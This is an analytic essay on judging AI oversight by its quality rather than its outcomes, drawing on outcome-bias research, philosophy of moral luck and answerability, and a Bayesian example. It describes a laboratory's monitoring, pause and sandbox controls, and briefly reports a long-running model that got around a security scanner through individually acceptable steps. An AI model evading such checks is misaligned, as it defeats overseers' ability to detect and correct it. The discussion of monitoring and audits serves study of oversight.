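# Judging the quality of AI oversight separately from how things turned out

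## Oversight quality and outcomes: the basic distinction

AI oversight is an organisation's use of people, tools and rules to monitor, approve, correct or stop its AI systems. Its purpose is to reduce risk, but chance always affects the result, so a serious accident can follow a careful check and may not follow a careless one. The outcome is therefore an unreliable guide to how well the overseers did their work, even though it is the easiest thing for a manager, outside auditor or regulator to observe afterwards.

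Decision analysts, who study choice under uncertainty, have long treated the distinction between a decision's quality and its outcome as basic. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) quote the decision analyst Ward Edwards, who compared a decision to a bet, since its quality depends on the stakes and the odds, whatever happens next. The distinction is harder to apply to AI oversight, partly because so much of that oversight now happens in software and partly because the companies being judged hold most of the evidence.

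### What oversight consists of

Most definitions of oversight start from people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, requires at least one human who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats monitoring and intervention as the two basic activities, but adds that technology may support the humans and that the work is often spread across several people and organisations. In a large AI laboratory in 2026, technology does most of the monitoring.

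OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published enough about its oversight arrangements to serve as an example. The highest level of oversight is human approval. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for deploying OpenAI's most capable models. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

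OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitoring in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

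Access limits work whether or not anyone is watching. OpenAI runs code from its models inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and separates risky work from the internet. By October 2026 it had moved to offline environments for training and testing, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The last control is the power to halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In August 2026 the company reported a larger halt, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the models it was preparing for release.

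Some of the most important oversight takes place before a system acts. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. The agent saves no time if the researcher approves each reply, but harm may become visible too late if the researcher reviews only broad patterns. They propose that the researcher set rules, limits and conditions for escalation in advance, then inspect the results and revise the rules. When such an agent causes harm, it may be that no human approved the harmful action, and anyone judging the oversight has to examine instructions that someone wrote weeks earlier.

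### Decisions, overseers and systems

A verdict on "the oversight" can be about one decision, one overseer or the whole system. Baron and Hershey made a similar distinction when they asked people to rate the thinking behind a decision, the competence of the person who made it, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. To assess a single decision, a judge needs the file as it stood at the time. Assessing an engineer takes many decisions, because a competent engineer can still make a bad one.

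The judge also needs to know whether the engineer could oversee the system at all. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions: the power to change what the system does, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive), and intentions that fit the role. A judge can check all four before any accident. The first was missing in a case EDPS describes. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it, so the oversight was weak however diligent the group's members were.

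Conversely, a system can be unsound even when every approval is defensible. In July 2026 OpenAI described a long-running model that got around a security scanner. Each step could look acceptable, but together the steps led to a result nobody would have approved. Gaube and colleagues allow for this by separating real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many outputs, and from compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects one AI-written report, a developer notices that the tool's accuracy is drifting, and a compliance officer orders retraining. A fault in the developer's work may never show in any single report the radiologist reads.

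### Four combinations

Oversight is sound if it was adequate to the risk, given what the overseers knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. The definition doesn't include what happened afterward, so harm may or may not follow either sound or unsound oversight. Suppose an AI agent can modify a laboratory's internal software, but an engineer must approve every change.

| | No harm follows | Harm follows |
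|---|---|---|
| **Sound oversight** | The engineer tries a change on an isolated copy, finds no problem and approves it. It works. | The engineer runs the same test, but a flaw in the isolation software, unknown to anyone, lets the agent reach customer records. |
| **Unsound oversight** | The engineer approves two hundred changes in an afternoon without opening them. All happen to be harmless. | The engineer approves two hundred unopened changes, and one of them wipes the backups. |

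A judge who looks only at the result reaches the right verdict when quality and result agree, but goes wrong in the other two cells. The engineer who approved two hundred unread changes without mishap has a clean record and impressive output, and a manager who goes by results will ask everyone to work that fast. The engineer who tested properly and was unlucky faces an inquiry, and the laboratory may drop a good test because it "failed". The first error is hard to notice when accidents are rare. If careless approval leads to disaster in one year out of fifty, it looks successful in the other forty-nine.

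A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either by chance or because a safeguard worked. Suppose the change that would have wiped the backups goes through unread, but the agent lacks permission to delete them. The review failed, but the permission limit worked. If the backups survive only because a technician had unplugged the drive that morning, no part of the oversight worked. The count of harmful incidents is zero in both cases.

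Some definitions in the field include results. Gaube and colleagues assess oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and EDPS reserves the word "effective" for human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. An accident can still happen on a particular day when its likelihood has been reduced, so the unlucky engineer's oversight can still count as good under the first definition. EDPS's wording is harder to apply to a single case, since a careful check that failed to prevent a leak had no such impact. It makes more sense as a description of how an arrangement performs over many cases.

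### What the overseers could have found out

Baron and Hershey sort information by whether the person deciding, the person judging the decision, or both have it. Only the person judging knows the outcome, and Baron and Hershey hold that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to its quality. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) applied this research by advising staff who review cases to consider the information known at the time before giving feedback.

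By itself, that advice would excuse an overseer who never looks at anything, because they would know nothing. The second half of the standard, "or could reasonably have found out", adds a duty to look. The engineer who approved two hundred changes without opening them did not know that one would wipe the backups, but is still at fault because opening the file would have revealed it. An overseer is not at fault for missing the unknown flaw in the isolation software, because no reasonable search would have exposed it.

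How much checking is reasonable depends on the stakes, how burdensome the check is and any warning signs. Sterz and colleagues ask for sufficient knowledge, which need not be perfect. The duty also falls on the organisation. Gaube and colleagues list ways in which relevant signals fail to reach overseers, such as when a system hides or delays them, or scatters them over several tools. If a night-shift reviewer's screen omits half the running jobs, the reviewer may have done everything possible with the rest, but whoever designed the screen has fallen short.

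In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and other model use involving tools, because it had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous. Not knowing what happened in the unmonitored runs would hardly excuse the company unless it could also defend the decision to leave them unmonitored. That defence would depend on how burdensome wider monitoring would have been and on what the company had reason to believe about its models. Opinions differed on the second point. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of that year's incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the models had improved faster than the company expected and that there were also things it could change internally. Under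 the standard, only the unexpectedly fast improvement could excuse the company, and only if its expectations were reasonable.

Baum and colleagues go further and argue that whoever sets an agent to work must answer for its conduct, even when not at fault, because that person had an earlier chance to take precautions. An overseer could then meet the standard of soundness and still owe an explanation to the people affected.

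The duty to gather information can be misused after an accident, when it is easy to name a missing check. Baron and Hershey observe that the argument for gathering more information is equally true whether things go well or badly, and that a bad outcome only makes it more noticeable. A fair judge therefore expects the same checks in cases where nothing went wrong.

### Outcome bias, hindsight bias and moral luck

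Two laboratories are about to release the same AI agent. In each, a release manager reads the same safety file, which lists a 2% chance of a serious leak of private data in the first month, and approves the release. One agent then leaks data and the other does not.

A reviewer who accepts the 2% figure, knows that both managers had the same file, and still rates the first manager's decision as worse shows outcome bias. Outcome bias means rating a decision as better or worse because of its result, when the result adds no relevant information about the decision. The last condition matters because a reviewer who had never seen the file could fairly treat the leak as a hint that the manager had ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey removed that possibility in their experiments by giving participants the odds, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first of those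 experiments with 692 people.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once the result is known, how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. A second reviewer hears of the leak and insists that the risk was obviously nearer 20%, although nothing in the file supported that estimate. The two biases can add up, because the inflated risk estimate makes the approval look reckless and knowledge of the leak then lowers the rating further.

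A third reviewer makes neither mistake. This reviewer agrees that the risk was 2% and that the two decisions were equally good, yet feels that the manager whose release exposed people's private data deserves more blame. This feeling is an example of what philosophers call moral luck, the apparent fact that people deserve more or less blame because of things outside their control. Luck in results is the kind that matters most for oversight. A better estimate of the risk would correct the second reviewer, but it would not show whether the third is right, and philosophers disagree about whether the feeling is a mistake.

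### What the judgement is for

Whether the leak should count depends on why someone is judging. If the aim is to learn, the leak counts as a new observation. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards. A player who draws a red card learns something about a deck of unknown composition, but would learn nothing about an ordinary deck if each card is put back. A new AI agent resembles the unknown deck, so the leak should raise everyone's estimate of the risk, even though the release was a reasonable decision. People can learn the same thing from a near miss, with less harm.

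Blame depends on what the manager knew, could have found out and had the power to do. Baron and Hershey still defend punishing worse consequences more heavily as a general rule, because outsiders can rarely establish what a person knew, and the severity of the damage is a clue to how careless the person was. The case for this rule weakens as better records make it easier to establish what the person knew.

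Compensation depends on the outcome, since without harm there is nothing to compensate. Whether the quality of the oversight also matters depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care, so the careful laboratory with the leak owes its users money without necessarily having done anything wrong.

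Deciding whether to let a training run continue means judging its future safety. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The leak might invalidate such an argument and justify halting the run even if nobody was at fault. A month without a leak would support the argument only slightly.

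These purposes can also favor different oversight designs. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), participants supervised an autonomous delivery drone, and in one version the software limited what they could do and always recommended the correct step. This made the process safer, but a person with so little choice is hard to blame, which weakens one reason for having a human there. Sterz and colleagues, by contrast, hold that an overseer is effective only if morally responsible. The drone result suggests that a laboratory may sometimes have to choose between preventing accidents and keeping someone who can be held responsible for them.

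### Who can see what

The laboratory has the most information, including the logs, the monitor settings and access to the staff who made the decisions, but its logs may be incomplete. Logs also do not always show whether an overseer was right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that calling an overseer's decision biased requires knowing the correct answer, and in matters such as fair selection, the company that built a system and the company that uses it may disagree about what the correct answer is.

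Auditors can examine only what a laboratory gives them access to, and only for as long as the access lasts. In the summer of 2026, one employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they had access to the company's code, monitor settings and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen staff. This is deep access by ordinary auditing standards. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. It described the monitoring as it stood on 21 July and did not cover changes then under way.

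Regulators have a narrower view of what happens before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its duties under Californian and EU law, applies its risk assessments to released models and only in some cases to models in internal use. For much of the rest, regulators and the public depend on what a company chooses to disclose. Chen told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. Under OpenAI's voluntary procedure, any employee can flag a case, but the company's safety and alignment teams review the case, and an employee they overrule can appeal only to senior leadership. To an outsider, a short list of incidents could mean either that the oversight is good or that the monitors miss most of what goes wrong.

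## Philosophical arguments about luck and blame

Since 1976, when Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel debated moral luck at a symposium, philosophers have disagreed about the feeling that the unlucky release manager deserves more blame than the lucky one. The disagreement bears on whether a laboratory may treat a careless reviewer more harshly after an accident than after a lucky escape, and whether it may blame a careful reviewer at all.

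### The control principle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines the Control Principle as the idea that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. It follows that two people deserve the same assessment if they differ only in things that neither of them controls. Many everyday judgements fit the principle. For example, if a woman steps on your toes and you then learn that someone pushed her, you stop blaming her.

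Some everyday judgements conflict with the principle that people should be judged only for what they can control. *Moral Luck* (Nagel, 1979) describes a truck driver who runs over a child. A driver who was entirely without fault will feel terrible but has no reason to blame themselves. If the driver had neglected to have the brakes checked, and the bad brakes contributed to the death, the driver will feel to blame for the death. The same driver would have felt only slightly to blame for the same neglect if no child had run into the road, which the driver could not control. Similarly, the law punishes attempted murder less severely than murder, even if the victim survives only because a bird flew into the path of the bullet.

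Nagel argues that these reactions are more than shock at the result, because people can make the same judgement before they know it. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath realises, while rushing upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it has not. An engineer who remembers approving a change to the backup system without reading it is in a similar position until someone checks the backups.

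Nagel suggests that blame for negligence seems to correspond to the person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. By this formula, a faultless overseer deserves no blame, however bad the accident. The formula can only be approximate, because it would also give zero blame to every careless overseer whose carelessness caused no harm, and Nagel thinks a driver who hasn't had his brakes checked deserves a little blame even if there is no accident.

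Nagel is less willing to excuse people who knowingly take a gamble. He denies that any choice they make, given what they know, is sure to be beyond reproach however things turn out, because the result partly determines what they have done. One of his examples is Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who signed the Munich agreement with Hitler in 1938. Had Hitler died soon after occupying the Sudetenland, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but would not have been party to so great a moral disaster. A manager who accepts a 2% chance of a leak is also deciding under uncertainty, so on this view the manager could face reproach even for a sound release. Yet Nagel also finds it rational to ignore later events and judge such a choice by the probabilities. He finds both views compelling and does not choose between them.

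Nagel also thinks that counterexamples cannot refute the Control Principle, because whenever we notice a new way in which someone lacked control, we are persuaded that it matters in that case too. He lists four kinds of luck that raise the problem. A reviewer has luck in results if a careless approval does no harm, and luck in circumstances if the dangerous request arrives during a colleague's shift. A naturally patient reviewer has luck in character, which Nagel calls constitutive luck. Luck in causes covers the earlier events that determined the reviewer's choice, and is essentially the old problem of free will. If we set aside everything that depends on these four kinds of luck, there is nothing left to blame anyone for, and Nagel concludes that in a sense the problem has no solution.

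Luck in results is the easiest of the four to isolate, because the conduct can be identical and only later events differ.

### The lorry driver's regret

In his essay, which the website Information Philosopher reproduces, Williams concentrates on a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels differently about it from any spectator, even a passenger in the cab. Williams calls this feeling agent-regret. People can feel it only about their own actions, and it often leads them to try to make amends. Williams says friends will rightly try to comfort the driver, but they would have doubts about a driver who accepted the comfort too readily.

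One test of agent-regret is how the driver reacts to an insurance payout. Suppose someone else has already paid the premiums and the victim's family receives the money. If learning this settles the driver's unease, the driver regarded the death as a cost that somebody had to bear. A driver with agent-regret would still want to do something for the family.

A person can feel agent-regret without being to blame, and Williams adds in a note that punishment is a different matter. His lorry driver example therefore gives a laboratory no reason to discipline a careful manager after a leak, though the laboratory might reasonably be troubled if the manager felt nothing.

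Williams makes the bolder claim that only success can justify the choice of a fictionalised Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to become a painter. An injury on the way to Tahiti would ruin the project without proving Gauguin wrong, but he would be proved wrong if he turned out to be a poor painter. Nagel objects that Gauguin's deepest feelings about the choice may depend on success without being moral feelings.

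Williams gives little support to a laboratory that defends a reckless release on the grounds that the release succeeded. His claim covers choices that shape a whole life. In repeated activities, he says, people's regrets depend more on how they deliberated than on how a particular case came out, since they can deliberate better next time. Approving software changes is a repeated activity. He also says that a trustee of children's money is not entitled to gamble with it, even if the children would keep any winnings, and that winning does not remove the objection. An overseer who approves a dangerous release is likewise gambling with what belongs to other people.

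### Denying that results change blame

Michael Zimmerman accepts the Control Principle and tries to explain why results still seem to matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes the scope of a person's responsibility, which is what they are responsible for, from its degree, which is how blameworthy they are. Suppose two engineers each approve two hundred changes without opening them, and a change that the first engineer approved wipes the backups. On this view, the two engineers are equally blameworthy, but the first is to blame for the lost backups as well as for the carelessness.

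This answer is attractive because it allows that the accident matters. An investigator can record that the first engineer's approval led to the loss and still recommend the same reprimand for both engineers.

David Enoch supports the same conclusion with the example of a basketball coach who must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. We can assess whether the choice was rational without knowing whether the ball went in. Enoch argues that we have reason to want moral assessments of this kind too, because how well people act in the circumstances they face predicts their future conduct better than a single result does. This gives a laboratory good reason to care about the distinction, since it must decide whom to trust with the next release. Sometimes a result reveals something about the person that the file does not, but then it matters as evidence about that person.

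Matt Talbert considers two assassins who shoot the same victim. In one version, either shot alone would have killed; in another, both were necessary. Philosophers disagree about which version makes each assassin more of a cause of the death, because they hold different theories of causation. Talbert finds it implausible that we must settle on a theory of causation before we can say how blameworthy the assassins are. He argues that if someone's causal contribution to an outcome doesn't affect the degree of blame, the outcome itself doesn't either. This is useful when several reviewers miss the same fault, because an investigator can say how careless each was without deciding whose approval was decisive.

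Zimmerman's view has implications that are hard to accept, because he applies it to luck in circumstances as well as luck in results. It implies that a person who would freely have committed murder, but was deaf and missed the insult that would have provoked him, is as blameworthy as an actual murderer. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who never received a dangerous request but would have approved it is as blameworthy as one who received it and did approve it. Critics doubt that there is always a fact about what someone would have done, or that a person can be responsible without being responsible for anything. Someone who rejects these implications can apply Zimmerman's distinction to luck in results alone, but then needs a reason not to extend it to luck in circumstances.

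### Treating results as evidence

Another way to keep the Control Principle is to treat results only as evidence of fault. We rarely know how determined an attacker was or how carefully an engineer read a file, so we judge partly by the outcome. We blame the successful attacker more because success suggests a more serious attempt. On this view, if we knew that two people had done exactly the same thing with the same attitude, we would no longer want to treat them differently, even if the results differed. Survey experiments lend this some support, since people who compare two such cases side by side tend to blame both agents equally.

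The argument explains why people so often base blame on results. How strongly harm suggests carelessness depends on how much more often careless work leads to harm than careful work does. But if we know from the logs that neither engineer opened any files, we learn nothing more from the lost backups about how either one reviewed the changes.

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis accepts that outcomes provide some evidence but thinks it unjust to punish people on that basis. He considers the claim that we punish successful attempts more heavily because they were more wholehearted. He replies that a wholehearted attempt may fail and a half-hearted one succeed, and that courts often have better evidence of how hard someone tried. He then supposes that older criminals tend to be more wholehearted, and that age is a better guide to this than success.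 Even then, he argues, punishing people in proportion to their age would be far from just. The same objection applies to an investigator who has the review records but judges the oversight by the accident instead.

### Accepting that results change blame

Some philosophers reject the Control Principle and hold that the careless engineer who lost the backups really is more blameworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher of law Michael Moore points out that we resent people more when they succeed in causing harm and feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that whoever causes harm is more to blame. Defenders of the Control Principle already have two rival explanations: we are inferring fault from harm, or we are confusing the scope of blame with its degree.

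Moore also questions whether "luck" is the right word. If a gunman aims at someone and hits, we would not ordinarily call the hit lucky, even though the gunman could not control the wind. We would call it luck if a freak gust deflected the bullet. On this view, blame may still depend on some things outside a person's control, even if it does not depend on freak events. The lost backups would then not excuse the careless engineer, since reviews exist to prevent that sort of accident. A leak through a flaw that nobody could have found looks much more like the freak gust.

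Hartman, in *In Defense of Moral Luck*, also holds that luck in results can partly determine how blameworthy someone is. He compares three would-be murderers with the same plan. Sneezy sneezes and cannot pull the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird intercepts the bullet. Bulls-Eye fires and hits his target. Hartman expects readers to agree that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target, even though only luck in circumstances separates them. Since Off-Target differs from Bulls-Eye in much the same way, he concludes that Off-Target is probably less blameworthy than Bulls-Eye.

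The argument challenges anyone who accepts one kind of luck and rejects the other. Its weakest point is the first comparison, because a reader can say that Sneezy and Off-Target are equally blameworthy. The difference is clearer between a Nazi collaborator and someone who would have collaborated but moved to Argentina in 1929. However, their lives differ so much that the pair no longer resembles two shooters whose bullets happen to land differently.

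Michael Otsuka's version is easier to apply to oversight. He holds that people can be blameworthy only if they had enough control to avoid all blame. If they take a risk they could have declined, the resulting harm can increase the blame they deserve. A careful driver who hits a dog is blameless, but a reckless driver who hits one may deserve more blame than a reckless driver who gets home safely. Otsuka and Zimmerman would both consider an engineer who tested a change properly blameless. They disagree about whether a careless engineer who caused damage deserves more blame than an equally careless engineer who didn't. The disagreement matters for penalties, but it doesn't affect the judgement that both careless engineers' oversight was unsound.

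### Taking on more than others may demand

Susan Wolf looks for a position between these camps. In *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), she describes a nameless virtue of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences, even consequences for which one is not responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she compares it to generosity because it involves a willingness to give more than justice requires. In her view, if two drivers are equally negligent but only one hits a child, that driver ought to respond differently from the other, though other people should not judge that driver's conduct more harshly.

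After a leak, a manager with this virtue might contact the affected users and help repair the damage without first establishing who was at fault. Wolf's account explains this response without making the manager more blameworthy. It also fits Williams's observation that we would think less of the lorry driver if he shrugged off the accident.

Moore replies that if greater self-blame is appropriate after greater harm, there is no good reason left to deny that results change blame. Another critic, Darren Domsky, thinks Wolf misdescribes our reactions. He says we not only want the unlucky driver to feel worse but also judge that driver to be more blameworthy. Wolf can accept that we make this judgement and answer that it is mistaken, but she then needs one of the earlier explanations for the mistake.

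Organisations also face a practical difficulty. A laboratory that requires its staff to take on extra responsibility makes a generous act into a duty. If it treats a manager's readiness to take responsibility as an admission of fault, managers will soon learn to say as little as possible.

### Punishment as a lottery

It may be fair to punish two equally blameworthy people differently. Lewis imagines Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy with the same malice. Dee kills and Dum misses, so Dee is put to death and Dum gets a short prison sentence. Lewis finds no difference between them that could justify the unequal sentences, since they are equally wicked and put their victims at equal risk. The law also cannot deter success separately from attempts, because nobody who attempts a murder then chooses whether to succeed.

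Lewis then asks whether a lottery would be fair. Everyone guilty of attempted murder, successful or not, would draw a straw, and those who drew a short one would die. The criminal would face a risk of death similar to the one he had imposed on someone else, so a more dangerous attempt would mean fewer long straws. Armies have used such a system, punishing a mutinous regiment by killing one soldier in ten. Lewis suggests that existing law is a disguised version of this lottery, with the victim's fate replacing the straw.

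Such a lottery treats people alike in that all face the same odds under the same rule, but afterwards some are dead and others go free. Lewis thinks the comparison makes at least an initial case that the existing practice is just, and that it is a better defence than the older ones. He still suspects that no adequate justification exists.

A laboratory that disciplines careless reviewers only when their approvals cause harm is also running a lottery, but without two features that make Lewis's lottery look fair. A court has already found everyone in Lewis's lottery guilty, whereas the laboratory may never examine the careless reviewers whose approvals did no harm. And if the laboratory disciplines reviewers on the basis of accidents alone, careful reviewers risk being disciplined too. Such penalties might still encourage care, but that is a question about incentives more than desert.

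### Answering for harm without being to blame

The arguments so far don't settle what a careful manager owes to the people whose data leaked. Baum and colleagues address this by distinguishing being answerable from being blameworthy. A person who is answerable for a harm owes the people affected an explanation of their conduct, while a person who is blameworthy is a fitting target for resentment or indignation. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever is in charge of an AI agent owes such an explanation for any harm within the scope of their role, even if they were not at fault. The paper calls this duty strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict liability in law.

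In their example, a researcher's correspondence agent declines many meeting requests over a week. Each refusal is reasonable, but together they leave a student without supervision. The student may demand an answer from the researcher. The researcher could justify the refusals by arguing that the instructions had the right priorities and that nothing went wrong. Alternatively, the researcher could offer an excuse, conceding that the instructions should have treated supervision differently but arguing that they could not reasonably have been expected to realise this. If neither reply succeeds, the researcher may be to blame.

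The researcher could also reply that the agent did not cause the harm, or that preventing it was not part of the researcher's role. But the researcher cannot refuse to answer on the grounds that nobody can reconstruct how the agent reached its decisions, because the researcher's duties to students entitle the student to an answer even when no technical explanation is available.

The most serious objection to strict answerability comes from the philosopher David Shoemaker. He argues that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation at hand, to respond to the reasons against what they did. Nobody has that opportunity if the harm was unforeseeable. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that there was an earlier opportunity. The researcher could not have foreseen the particular leak of a confidential draft, but could take precautions against leaks in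 general, and did so because leaks are harmful. This shows why the researcher has something to explain, but it may not answer Shoemaker. He could accept that the researcher owes an account of the precautions and deny that this amounts to answering for a leak that no reasonable precaution would have stopped.

Baum and colleagues then work through three cases.

In the first case, the oversight is reasonable and harm happens anyway. The researcher gives the agent suitable instructions, checks its conduct and revises the instructions when necessary, but the agent exposes a confidential draft through a kind of exchange that had never come up before. The researcher is not to blame for the leak but must answer for it, and can do so by producing the instructions, the record of what the agent did and the results of earlier checks. On theories that require fault or foresight, nobody would be responsible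 for the leak.

In the second case, the researcher in charge was negligent. They might have left an obvious duty of confidentiality out of the instructions, or never looked at what the agent was doing. These are failures of specification and inspection, and ordinary blame for fault applies. Fault depends on what could reasonably have been expected of someone in the researcher's position, given what the system allowed.

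The third case is a failure in the system's design. The researcher's instructions and checks are reasonable, but the system cannot represent the instructions properly, or the agent fails to follow them. The company that supplied the system must answer for this, and the researcher may have to as well. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided, so neither party's responsibility reduces the other's. They also hold that people should postpone using a system that nobody can properly oversee. A user who knew of the design fault and went ahead would therefore have to defend that decision.

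### Whether the separation removes the problem

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme redistributes moral luck without abolishing it. The person in charge depends less on whether the agent happens to act well on a given occasion and more on whether the instructions happen to cover the situations that arise. The danger is that a judge will treat bad luck as fault, reasoning that any instructions that failed to cover the case must have been inadequate. Baum and colleagues reply that the duty to answer holds whether things go well or badly, so nobody has to find fault to demand an explanation. Luck can still affect whether the explanation ends in a justification, an excuse or blame, but they think the distinction between faulty instructions and an innocent failure to anticipate resolves that problem.

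The reply works best for the careful manager. After a serious leak there is strong pressure to hold someone responsible, and if blame is the only way to do so, investigators have a motive to find a fault. A duty to explain relieves some of that pressure. But Nagel did not regard this kind of case as moral luck, since his faultless driver has no reason for self-reproach. His problem concerns drivers who are equally negligent but kill different numbers of people. Strict answerability exposes both drivers to blame without settling whether one deserves more, so a laboratory still has to choose between Zimmerman's and Hartman's positions.

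The distinction between a fault and an innocent failure to anticipate is also hard to apply. Someone has to decide whether the researcher should have foreseen the exchange that exposed the draft, usually already knowing that it happened. Luck in results can then affect the verdict through hindsight bias.

Luck also determines who has to answer. Two managers may equally owe an explanation, but usually only the one whose agent leaked data will face an angry user with reason to ask for one. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that affected people need recognised standing and resources before they can challenge anyone. They also limit their account to a single person in charge of one or more agents, and say that it needs further work before it can cover an institution. In a large laboratory, where one team writes the rules and another watches the alerts, it may first be difficult to establish who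 owes the explanation.

Inspection can correct part of the imbalance. Under the scheme, the person in charge reviews the agent's conduct at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has complained. A laboratory could do the same with its managers by asking them to explain a random sample of releases, most of which will have gone well. A manager who approved a release without reading the safety file would then sometimes have to account for it before anything leaked.

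## What an outcome reveals, and when penalties should follow it

Only someone with access to the files can ask managers to explain a random sample of releases. A regulator or an injured user may know little more than that an accident happened, and for them the accident is evidence about the oversight. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when people are right to judge a decision by its outcome. According to a reply of the same title by Lipshitz (1995), Hershey and Baron criticised earlier research for failing to establish that such judgements are biased.

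Baron and Hershey argued in 1988 that results are most useful for judging a decision when the person who made it knew a great deal that the judge cannot see, especially if that person has a motive to mislead the judge about it. A judge who knows only that a disaster happened, such as a space-shuttle accident, can reasonably start from the hypothesis that a bad decision caused it. They suspect that people learn to judge decisions by their results because this generally works, and then keep doing so when they have better evidence. They think the habit is usually harmless, but worry about it more when a severe punishment depends on the verdict.

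AI laboratories have reason to present their own oversight favourably, so a regulator can give an accident more weight when judging that oversight than the laboratory's own investigators should, since they can read the logs.

Lipshitz objected that Hershey and Baron's argument rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that if it rained the grass would be wet, the grass is wet, and so it rained. Applied to oversight, the argument would be that weak oversight tends to lead to harm, harm occurred, and so the oversight was probably weak. The objection has some force, because the conclusion also depends on how common weak oversight was to begin with.

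### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how to revise a probability given new evidence. Suppose sound oversight lets serious harm through in 2% of years and weak oversight does so in 10%. Before seeing any results, a regulator thinks a laboratory is equally likely to have either.

Suppose there are 1,000 such laboratories, 500 sound and 500 weak. In one year, 10 of the sound laboratories and 50 of the weak ones cause serious harm. Only 10 of these 60 are sound, so one serious harm lowers the probability that a laboratory is sound from 50% to about 17%. Of the other 940 laboratories, 490 are sound, so a year without serious harm raises the probability to only about 52%.

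Over several years, it is easier to work with odds:

odds of soundness afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if sound ÷ chance of the evidence if weak)

The odds that the oversight is good start at 1 to 1. Each quiet year multiplies them by 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.089, so ten quiet years multiply them by about 2.34, to a probability of about 70%. One harm divides the odds by five, which takes about 19 quiet years to offset. A quiet year is weak evidence because both good and bad oversight nearly always produce one.

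The table includes figures for near misses, on the assumption that they occur in 20% of years under sound oversight and 60% under weak oversight. Every row starts from 50%.

| Evidence | Chance if sound | Chance if weak | Probability of soundness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year without serious harm | 98% | 90% | 52% |
| Ten years without serious harm | 82% | 35% | 70% |
| One year with serious harm | 2% | 10% | 17% |
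| One year without a near miss | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| One year with a near miss | 20% | 60% | 25% |

### Changing the assumptions

The starting probability matters a great deal. If 900 of the 1,000 laboratories were sound, 18 of them and 10 of the 100 weak ones would cause serious harm in a year. A laboratory that had a serious accident would then still have a 64% chance of being sound. In this example, an accident always counts against a laboratory, but it does not always make weak oversight the more likely explanation. A regulator should take this part of Lipshitz's objection seriously.

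An accident also matters less when the judge already knows a lot about the oversight. If a thorough audit has put the probability that the oversight is sound at 95%, one accident lowers it to about 79%. A judge who could see everything relevant about the oversight would have no reason to change the verdict after an accident.

The example assumes that the models can do serious harm if oversight fails. If they can't, every year is quiet at every laboratory, and the probability stays at 50% however long the clean record lasts. METR judged that the risk of catastrophe from the models of Anthropic, which develops Claude, was low mainly because of their limited capabilities. To that extent, the absence of a catastrophe is almost no evidence about the safeguards. The danger is that when a more capable model arrives, people will credit the safeguards with safety that was due to the weakness of earlier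 models.

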